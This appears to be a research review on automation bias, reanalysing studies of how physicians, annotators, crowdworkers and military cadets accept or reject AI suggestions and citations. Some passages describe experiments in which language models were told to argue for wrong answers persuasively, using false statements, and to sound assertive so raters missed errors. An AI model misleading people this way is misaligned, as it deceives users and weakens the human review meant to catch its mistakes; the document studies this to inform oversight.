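The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about dermatology, making 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer chosen by CORA, a language model that searches medical texts, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

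RAIR and RSR separate the useful changes from the harmful ones. The table splits both by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
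| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When CORA was right, a passage that seemed supportive went with many more corrections. When CORA was wrong, it went with a collapse in resistance. Physicians abandoned 15 of 23 right answers if they saw support for the wrong one, and only 2 of 25 if they did not. (That makes 17 abandoned answers, not 23. The other six must have been right answers that CORA agreed with, which the physicians changed anyway.)

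The physicians had reason to consider the passages, because apparent support was evidence that CORA was right. In the table's 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%) where a passage seemed supportive, and in 50 of the 75 (67%) where none did. Apparent support therefore raised the odds that CORA was right from about 3.6 to 1 across all 219 cases to 5.3 to 1.

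But the physicians' behaviour changed far more than the odds justified. They moved away from their first answer in about 25% of cases without apparent support and 75% with it, while the chance that CORA was right rose by only 17 percentage points. The next table compares their choices with three simple rules they could have followed in the same 219 cases.

| Rule | Right final answers | RAIR | RSR |
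|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 48 | 0% | 100% |
| What the physicians did | 141 | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Switch only if a passage seems to support CORA | 146 | 70.8% | 52.1% |
| Always switch | 171 | 100% | 0% |

Accepting every answer from CORA would have been the best rule for accuracy, since CORA was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions and the physicians were right in 82.6%. The physicians could not have known this, because nobody told them how accurate CORA was or which of its answers were wrong.

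Accepting everything would also have defeated the purpose of having a reviewer. It would have let through all of CORA's errors, including the 48 where the physician had started with the right answer. Using their own judgement, physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases but failed to make 61 corrections, so they got fewer questions right than if they had accepted everything. But when the aim is to find out where the AI goes wrong, as it often is in evaluation, those 31 cases are the valuable ones, and a persuasive passage does the most harm in cases like them.

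Passages can mislead careful readers because it is easier to judge whether a passage is relevant than whether it proves the answer. Chanda and colleagues note that a source can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that makes the answer correct. Their physicians could not reliably tell such sources from ones that did contain that fact. The study's software also highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage, which made reading quicker and may have made the passages seem to match the answers more closely.

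It is less clear that the passages caused the physicians to change their minds, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. Each physician judged whether a passage supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer. A physician who found the answer convincing for some other reason might have read the passage generously, in which case the rating was a result of being persuaded. A plausible wrong answer is also more likely to have a text that seems to support it, and would be tempting even without a citation.

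No group saw CORA's answers without citations either, so the overall RSR of 64.6% might have been just as low, or lower, if physicians had seen only a letter for the chosen option. The evidence on other ways to display an AI's reasoning is mixed. Chanda and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, made radiologists quicker to defer to both right and wrong diagnoses. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, according to AuntMinnieEurope, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed altered recommendations. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, on mammograms they had already read twice.

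Chanda and colleagues also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that ratings would reflect the text rather than trust in an institution. The physicians were therefore responding to the content of the passages more than to the reputation of their sources. Changing one's mind because a passage seems to prove the point is closer to an honest mistake about evidence than to deference. Naming a famous textbook might have added an authority-cue effect, or it might have made no difference to physicians who had already read the passage.

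Only three of the 46 participants were residents, and 20 had at least ten years of practice after residency. Accuracy improved at every level of experience, but the study did not compare how well junior and senior physicians resisted wrong answers. Its 48 decisions would have been too few for a useful comparison. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' results suggest that residents would find it harder to reject a wrong answer. A citation might make this worse by removing a doubt that would otherwise have led them to ask a senior colleague.

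## Annotators who check labels suggested by AI

Many people who check AI outputs for a living lack a doctor's years of training and professional standing to protect. An annotator on an online platform may label company reports and political news on the same day, for a few pounds a task, and often starts from a label suggested by an AI. In experiments on this kind of work, annotators accepted many wrong labels, though how many depended heavily on whether they knew enough to judge them. Hardly any of the experiments varied how authoritative the label seemed.

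### Effort, early errors and bonus pay

The largest experiment is the greenhouse-gas one by Beck and colleagues, in which each worker checked ten tables. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggested figures, and they modelled the wrong ones on mistakes language models had made with similar tables. They randomised three features of the task independently, which gave eight versions.

To reject a suggestion, some workers only had to click "incorrect", while others also had to type in the correct figure. Those who had to type a figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions (more undercorrection) but rejected fewer of the right ones (less overcorrection). They were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time on the task.

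It may seem odd that accuracy did not fall when workers missed more errors. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones in the score, a rise of $u$ in undercorrection and a fall of $o$ in overcorrection change accuracy by

$$\frac{3o - 4u}{7}.$$

Accuracy therefore improves whenever $o$ is more than a third larger than $u$. The extra typing seems to have discouraged people from acting on weak doubts, many of which were mistaken. Some workers may also have looked for a replacement figure and found that the suggested one was right. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a careful search should also have exposed more of the wrong figures.

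All the workers read the same description of the AI, so the additional undercorrection came from effort rather than authority. A pipeline owner who looked only at accuracy would miss the undercorrection, which matters if the review is meant to find the AI's errors.

The second feature was the AI's early performance. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues had expected first impressions to last. Perhaps the workers judged each table afresh, or already had firm opinions about AI. Many may also have failed to notice the early errors.

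The third was a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers, which had no clear effect either. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect about 7.5 pence, or 4% on top of the £1.95 fee, so the result is weak evidence of what a substantial reward would do. Beck and colleagues think the workers were already trying hard. Many spent longer on the tables than expected, and some wrote to the researchers that the task interested them.

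### Errors that workers could not recognise

Workers caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the annotation rules, compared with 82% of spelling errors. If each of the four scored errors was of a different kind, the error that required understanding the rules accounts for about half of the wrong suggestions that workers accepted.

Deference could still explain why few workers detected the rule-based error, since someone who doesn't understand the rules might reasonably assume that the AI does. But workers' answers on another table make this explanation less convincing. The AI's suggested figure in that table was correct, but workers had to know the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this, and 79% rejected the figure.

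Anyone who deferred to the AI would have got that table right. A general tendency to accept its suggestions can explain why 69% of workers accepted the rule-based error, but not why even more rejected a correct figure. Missing knowledge can explain both, because people who misunderstand what they are looking for will accept some wrong suggestions and reject some correct ones. Training on the rules would probably have helped more than a warning about trusting AI.

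The 18% who accepted swapped digits are more likely to have deferred to the AI, since the correct number was on the screen and anyone could compare the two. But they may also have been careless. Beck and colleagues' experiment can't separate these possibilities because it had no group that worked without suggestions and no group that saw the same figures attributed to someone else.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

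Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, some of them had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and time spent.

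The researchers measured these attitudes but did not assign them, so the link may not be causal. People who know more about emissions, or who read more carefully, may also be more sceptical of AI. Attitudes were available for only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers, because 39% of survey respondents returned for the annotation task. The workers without survey answers performed much like the enthusiasts.

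Scepticism also helped accuracy more than it usually would, because more than half of the scored suggestions in this task were wrong. Suppose sceptics reject 10 percentage points more suggestions than enthusiasts do, whether the suggestions are right or wrong. If four out of seven suggestions were wrong, the sceptics' accuracy would be 1.4 points higher than the enthusiasts'. If only 10% were wrong, it would be 8 points lower. A company that recruited sceptics because of this experiment might catch more errors but end up with worse labels overall.

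### Labels with more than one defensible answer

Many annotation tasks ask for an interpretation, such as whether a comment is hostile or what motivated a speaker, rather than a fact that is either right or wrong, such as an emissions figure. In these tasks, AI suggestions can change the labels a great deal without any annotator accepting an obvious error.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations. The main set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19, and workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose.

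| Workers who had to agree on the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Because the workers all saw the same suggestions, majority voting made the change in their individual behaviour look larger than it was. If every worker had the same chance of choosing each of GPT-4's labels, that chance would have to be about 45% for a majority to choose 40% of the labels, and about 70% for a majority to choose 84%. Individuals were therefore perhaps 25 percentage points more likely to choose a label when they saw it as a suggestion.

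Such a shift can change what researchers conclude from the data. The majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes without suggestions and 19 with them, which moved it from the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination to the joint second most common.

Seeing the suggestions also made GPT-4 appear more accurate. The F1 score, a common measure of how well a model's labels match a reference set, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When Schroeder and colleagues tested a second model, Llama, in the same way, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

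In the evaluation pipeline described in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), human reviewers see labels suggested by a model judge, and their final labels become the reference for deciding which model judges to trust. If the reviewers lean towards the suggested labels, other judges that tend to give similar labels will appear more reliable than they are.

When annotators move towards a model's suggestions, their labels may sometimes improve. People who choose from a long list of labels overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their writers, an expert rechecked a subset made up largely of cases where annotators and a model disagreed. The annotators had usually been right when they applied a label, but for most labels they had missed many of the texts it fitted, often around half. For example, they had overlooked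 that an Italian complaint about a dish not looking vegetarian might come from a vegetarian. Because the subset focused on disagreements, it exaggerates how much annotators miss in general, but it shows that a model isn't always wrong when it disagrees with unassisted people.

Of these experiments, the one by Schroeder and colleagues comes closest to testing an authority cue. One group saw the heading "Suggested tags" and another saw "Suggested tags from AI", with the same tags underneath. A third saw the suggestions highlighted in the list of labels. The majority chose between 81% and 87% of GPT-4's labels in all three groups, so the words "from AI" changed that figure by six points at most. Workers also found the suggestions about equally helpful across the groups.

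This is evidence that annotators will follow a suggestion without being told that it comes from an AI. It is weaker evidence that authority played no part, because an unattributed suggestion on a page written by the person paying the workers may look like the answer that person expects. No group saw the tags attributed to someone the workers had reason to distrust.

### Explanations and confidence

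Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, measured more directly how individuals changed their minds. They asked 124 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify news snippets as left, centre or right. Each worker answered alone, then saw GPT-4's label and an explanation, and answered again. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 63% to 68% with a one-sentence explanation and from 59% to 75% with a three-point explanation.

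The short explanation led workers to switch to GPT-4's answer in a net 13% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, and the long one in about 40%. These shifts seem smaller than the one in the COVID-19 conversations, perhaps because the workers had committed to an answer before seeing the model's, but the tasks and the measures of agreement also differed.

A longer explanation gives a person more reasons to assess, so it is not purely an authority cue. It may also have made GPT-4 seem more thorough, regardless of how good the reasons were. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and GPT-4's labels also differed between the two versions for eight of the 60 articles. Workers who saw the longer explanation had about three times the odds of changing their answer, but final agreement did not differ significantly between the groups.

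GPT-4's labels matched the publisher's known leaning only about half the time, but workers became more confident after seeing them, whether or not the label matched. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers in most of the assisted groups also reported greater confidence and a better understanding of the task, but their failure rate on simple comprehension checks stayed about the same. An annotator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has checked the suggestion.

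Suggestions don't always save time, either. Workers in the COVID-19 experiment took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the tags were. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a project in which suggestions did save time. Two annotators checked a model's labels for sentiment and emotion in 40 pieces of text. When the labels were hidden, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the project went back to showing them. The time saving was easy to see, but with only two annotators, the project could easily have missed a real influence of the labels on their judgement.

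### Crowdworkers who disagreed with the AI

Crowdworkers can be good at rejecting wrong suggestions. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) had 54 experienced Mechanical Turk workers label 79 customer enquiries to a phone company, choosing from 21 labels such as "Network Complaints". One group worked without suggestions. The others saw the five labels a model ranked most likely, with its confidence in each. The top suggestion was right 44% of the time for a weak model and 59% for a stronger one.

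When the model's top suggestion was wrong, workers chose it in only 11% of cases with the weak model and 26% with the stronger one. Assistance seems to have helped overall. Accuracy was 72% without it, 79% with the weak model and 78% with the stronger one, though only the gain from the weak model was statistically significant.

Desmond and colleagues suggest that workers trusted the stronger model more and so checked it less. The weaker model was also often confident when it was plainly wrong, which may have made people more careful. But a stronger model makes fewer easy mistakes, so its remaining errors are probably harder for people to spot. Some of the 26% may be cases that workers would have got wrong in the same way on their own.

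This task differed from the emissions task in ways that favoured the workers. Most people can recognise a complaint about dropped calls, and everyone had practised on 21 examples with immediate feedback. Workers also chose a label from a list instead of answering yes or no to a suggestion. Each correct answer earned them two cents, up to a total of $1.58 on top of a $4.25 fee. All workers were offered this bonus, so its effect is unknown.

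Sorting the studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* by participants and task shows the same distinction between familiar and unfamiliar work.

| Participants and task | Studies with automation bias | Studies without |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, unfamiliar tasks | 5 | 0 |
| People with relevant training, tasks unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
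| Professionals, tasks like their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

(The counts of studies with automation bias add up to ten, but the survey reports nine, so one study seems to be counted twice.) With so few studies, one or two different results would change the overall pattern. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict future events, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. Such predictions are hard for anyone, so the difficulty may explain part of the difference.

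Workers in the emissions experiment seemed to make an effort and still failed on the tables they didn't understand, which gives some reason to doubt the survey's explanation, a lack of incentive. Being a professional isn't a reliable defence either. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often followed wrong advice when reading mammograms, even though this was their own job. The ability to recognise an error probably protects annotators more than belonging to a profession does, though none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

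### Insecure work and the wish to please

Skill may still not be enough if an annotator is afraid to use it. On most platforms the requester, the person or company that posts the task, decides whether to accept the work. An annotator whose work is rejected can lose the payment and, after a run of rejections, be shut out of future tasks, because requesters commonly use approval rates to exclude careless workers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, admitted only people with at least 90% of their earlier work approved.

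*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. It describes workers, particularly in poorer countries, who suppress their own judgement and try to guess what the requester wants because they fear they won't be paid. Requesters usually write the categories and guidelines and give them to annotators as instructions. When an example doesn't fit, the annotator has to make a choice that the finished dataset seldom records. Unpaid time spent finding tasks and dealing with the platform, which one study cited in the review put at 33%, also gives workers a reason to hurry.

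The same review describes a shift in annotation work from creating labels to checking labels made by machines. Munir and colleagues argue that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to disagree. Insecure employment may be part of the reason. A worker trying to guess what the requester wants may take the AI's label as a strong hint and approve it even if she privately disagrees. That would be more like obeying a superior than holding a mistaken belief about the AI.

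None of the studies discussed here tests whether insecure work makes annotators more likely to confirm AI suggestions. Munir and colleagues report the two as separate findings, and no experiment varied the risk of losing pay or future work to see whether annotators approved more AI outputs. The connection is plausible, but so is the opposite response. A worker who believes that the requester hired her to find mistakes might reject good labels to show that she is paying attention.

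*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an experiment showing that annotators respond to being watched. In it, 220 online workers identified the objects in 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw the suggestion of an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it if they had chosen something else. Everyone joined a short video call at the end to learn whether they had earned a bonus for accuracy. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had followed the AI and compare this with the average.

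The workers who expected this review switched to the AI's answer less often than the other group, which switched in 44% of rounds. The difference was 4.5 percentage points. Their final accuracy was also 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%, although the review could not affect their pay. More of them said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 of 110, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group). They apparently gave up some accuracy because they thought relying on the AI would look bad.

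In an exploratory analysis, the reduction came almost entirely from participants who were not white. That result needs to be replicated, because the groups were small and Almog also looked for differences by age and sex. If it replicates, the people who feel most exposed to judgement may also change their labels most when observed.

The effect was to make people reject the AI more often, but the review drew attention to how often they had followed it. An employer who counts how often annotators overrule the AI might instead make them more likely to accept its labels.

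## Claims of testing and a known track record

An annotator who can't judge a label on its content may still have a view of the system that produced it. Somebody may have told her that the system passed extensive tests, or she may have seen it get earlier labels right. A claim of testing is an authority cue, because anyone can attach it to an output without changing the output, while a track record is evidence only for someone who finds out which earlier labels were correct.

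### Cadets, civilians and a claim of testing

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how a claim of testing affected 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer.

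The recommendation supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that it was "still undergoing testing and being trained". The source, the description and whether the recommendation was right all varied at random from round to round. Describing the adviser as extensively tested and trained raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the analyst. Overall, people switched in about 23% of rounds.

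Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
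| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

These rates are probably about half the true ones. The public's rates for AI and human advice add up to 23%, the overall switching rate in the paper's summary statistics. The paper appears to have divided the switches in each condition by the rounds in both conditions. The cadets' rates likewise add up to nearly their overall rate of 14%. Comparisons between conditions should still hold, since the error would shrink every figure by a similar factor.

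Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to be well tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Neither feature had a significant effect in the public sample of 702, which was probably too small to detect an effect like the one among the 9,000.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. This fairly describes the cadets' habits, because tested systems usually are better. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others, and the cadets had no way to check the claim of testing, so it could draw them towards wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

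It is also unclear which description had the effect. Every recommendation came with one, so "still undergoing testing" may have put cadets off as much as "extensive testing" reassured them.

### Wrong advice and membership of a hierarchy

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time (20 of 516 rounds), compared with 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). If life in a hierarchy made people defer, the cadets' rate should have been higher than the public's.

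Those totals roughly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong, so the chance of being misled by a wrong recommendation must have been higher. Kahn and colleagues estimated that chance at 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), looking only at wrong recommendations and adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

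They also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use good automated advice. That interpretation is hard to accept, because the measure counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. It therefore seems to have counted people as rejecting right advice when they had already chosen the same answer. If half of the recommendations were right, cadets would have "rejected" almost 90% of the right ones, although they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help.

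The gap in accepting wrong advice looks more solid, but it may have little to do with military life. The public sample got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than a coin toss, which means many of the answers they gave up were guesses. Adjusting for practice scores can't fully remove this difference in skill, because five rounds measure skill only roughly.

Cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They took part in May 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz and Kahn had found that the rate of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least AI background to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The cadets' average AI background was past the peak. But adjusting for AI background did not remove the gap, so that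 background can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment didn't vary rank either. The adviser was a team member, not a superior officer, and no cadet risked anything by disagreeing. The results count against the idea that people from a hierarchy defer to any advice that is recommended as good, but they don't show what a cadet would do if a superior officer made the recommendation.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

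"Extensively tested" is vague, and participants never found out whether it was true. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave people a more precise claim and then let them compare it with the system's performance. They asked 1,994 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own.

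Some workers read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The claims were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They chose 40 cases on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference in how often workers followed the model came from the accuracy claim or its absence.

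Workers followed the model more often when they read that its accuracy was 90% or 95%. A claim of 60% or 70% made little difference compared with no claim. Halfway through, everyone saw a screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer before this screen, and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction had no significant effect, much like the bonus in the emissions task.

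The claim lost most, but not all, of its influence once workers saw how accurate the model was. In a second experiment, with 757 workers, a claim of 90% accuracy no longer had a significant advantage over a claim of 60% after workers saw that the model had been right only 55% of the time. In a third, with 1,042 workers, a claim of 90% still had an advantage over a claim of 50% after workers saw the same 55% accuracy. The third experiment also varied the observed accuracy while keeping the later predictions identical, and workers followed the model more if it had been more accurate earlier.

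People can also learn how much to trust a system's claims about individual answers. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was right. They improved with practice, even when the AI was more accurate on answers given with lower confidence. A reviewer can learn this only if she finds out which of her predictions were wrong.

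### Assistants with good and bad records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't discover an AI assistant's errors. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered those five again.

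In most conditions, the adviser was a language model. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer either every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The 123 psychology students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about.

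The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some students talked with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer.

The fourth experiment had 386 adult participants from Prolific, some of whom advised others. It compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from another participant, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

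| Experiment and condition | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

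With feedback, students in the third experiment followed a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%. The latter difference is not significant (p = 0.35), so it gives no reason to think that bad assistants are more persuasive. With about 50 students in each group, a good record could still have made students follow an assistant about 10 points more often without feedback, but that is far less than the 46-point difference with feedback.

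It was reasonable for these students to follow the assistant again, even though it was wrong on that question, so the 67% is not a sign of gullibility. They had just learned that they were wrong on two of four answers they felt sure about, while the assistant was right on all four. A rare error is more dangerous when an assistant has a good record, because people then have good reason to trust it.

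The 61% in the first experiment is harder to defend. Those students had seen the assistant get four answers wrong in a row, and they rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. But they also felt unsure of their own answer, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Trust was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a helpful assistant. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise.

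### AI advisers and human ones

Across all five conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, so the gap doesn't necessarily show deference to AI.

Most people who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was an AI. People with human advisers guessed no better than chance, and those who thought they were talking to an AI were about as likely to be persuaded as those who didn't. The content of the messages therefore seems to explain persuasion better than people's beliefs about who wrote them. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematical arguments in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the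 humans. The human advisers had to argue for an assigned side, often against their own answer, and may not have known enough to do it well.

This also limits the comparison with experiments that labelled the same advice as coming from an AI or a radiologist, since here the advice itself was different.

Explicit appeals to authority appeared in only 6% of conversations across the four experiments. When an AI disagreed with the participant, such appeals were associated with less success, but the association disappeared once Jones and colleagues accounted for other tactics. Flattery was associated with more success both before and after this adjustment. Advisers may have appealed to authority mainly when they were already losing the argument, so these figures can't be used to determine whether adding such an appeal helps.

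### When nobody learns the right answer

Annotators usually work under the conditions of the second experiment. A company pays them for labels because it doesn't yet have the right answers, and often nobody determines those answers later. The only feedback annotators typically get is a payment or a rejection. If the company judges quality by agreement with the AI or with other annotators who saw the AI's suggestions, even this feedback may teach them to trust the AI when it is wrong.

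Noticing an assistant's errors does not always stop people from following it. In the third experiment, students without feedback adopted 81% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, so they resisted some bad arguments. Yet those who had dealt with the unhelpful assistant were no more guarded on the fifth question. In the second experiment, students with the consistently wrong assistant reported more mistakes by it than students with the helpful one did, but followed it just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

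An annotator might likewise correct one bad label and approve the next without checking it more carefully. This could help explain why three wrong suggestions at the start of the emissions task did not meaningfully change how workers judged the rest. Workers who spotted those errors had nobody to confirm that they were right.

People without feedback look for other signs of quality, such as whether the system agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with 301 Mechanical Turk workers and the speed-dating task. The first 20 cases were ones that most people felt confident about, though they were not always right. The model was right on 70% of these cases in every group, but it agreed with the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group.

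Workers relied on the model more in ten further cases if it had agreed with them more before, whether its predictions were right or wrong. Everyone saw the same predictions in these cases. Workers also thought the model was more accurate if it had agreed with them more. When another 466 workers saw the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, that accuracy affected their reliance, but earlier agreement did not.

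*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes a simulation with a similar result. When the model of trust received the true answers, its level of trust in advisers depended on their accuracy, regardless of how often they agreed with the person they advised.

People who are usually right can judge an AI's quality fairly well by how often it agrees with them, but this can mislead beginners. Most workers in the emissions experiment rejected a correct figure, apparently because they didn't understand the two methods of counting emissions from electricity. An AI that shared their misunderstanding would have seemed more trustworthy to them than one that understood the methods.

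### Students and annotators

Students discussing puzzles are an imperfect stand-in for annotators. The students had five short conversations in one sitting, averaging little more than a minute each in the first experiment, and earned nothing extra for being right. An annotator may see thousands of suggestions from the same system over several months and have written guidelines to check them against. She may notice patterns that so few conversations could not reveal, or she may stop checking the suggestions.

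She also rarely gets a counterargument when she disagrees with a suggestion. A proposed label is more like the one-line hints in the third experiment, which changed 17% of answers on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. However, those students felt almost certain about the answers they gave up, and an annotator in an unfamiliar field may have no firm answer to begin with.

The assistants were also unusual in that they were instructed to be wrong four times in a row. Such a system should be easier to catch than one that unintentionally gets one label in ten wrong. If students without feedback didn't become wary of these assistants, annotators may well struggle to catch a system that makes only occasional mistakes.

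The students' ratings of their own expertise did not predict how well they resisted persuasion. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about whether real experts would resist better.

The participants in the fourth experiment were more like annotators, since they were older, paid and recruited from a platform that also supplies annotation workers. But everyone who received advice also received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether paid workers without feedback would be as slow as the students to notice a bad record.

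## Expert wording and appeals to policy in rated text

Reviewers who never find out whether an AI's earlier answers were right can still judge it by its wording. A language model can easily produce a confident tone, technical terms, a claimed profession or a reference to a rule, and any of these can make a wrong answer look as if somebody had checked it. Experiments suggest that raters overlook more errors in confident text and give lower ratings to text that expresses doubt. There is far less evidence on appeals to policy, and the best test of an institutional voice on low-ranking workers found that it made them more careful.

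### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to instructions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure of the topic. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked each answer for seven kinds of error, and the researchers checked about 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

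| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious answers, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive ones. Crowdworkers flagged more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in assertive answers.

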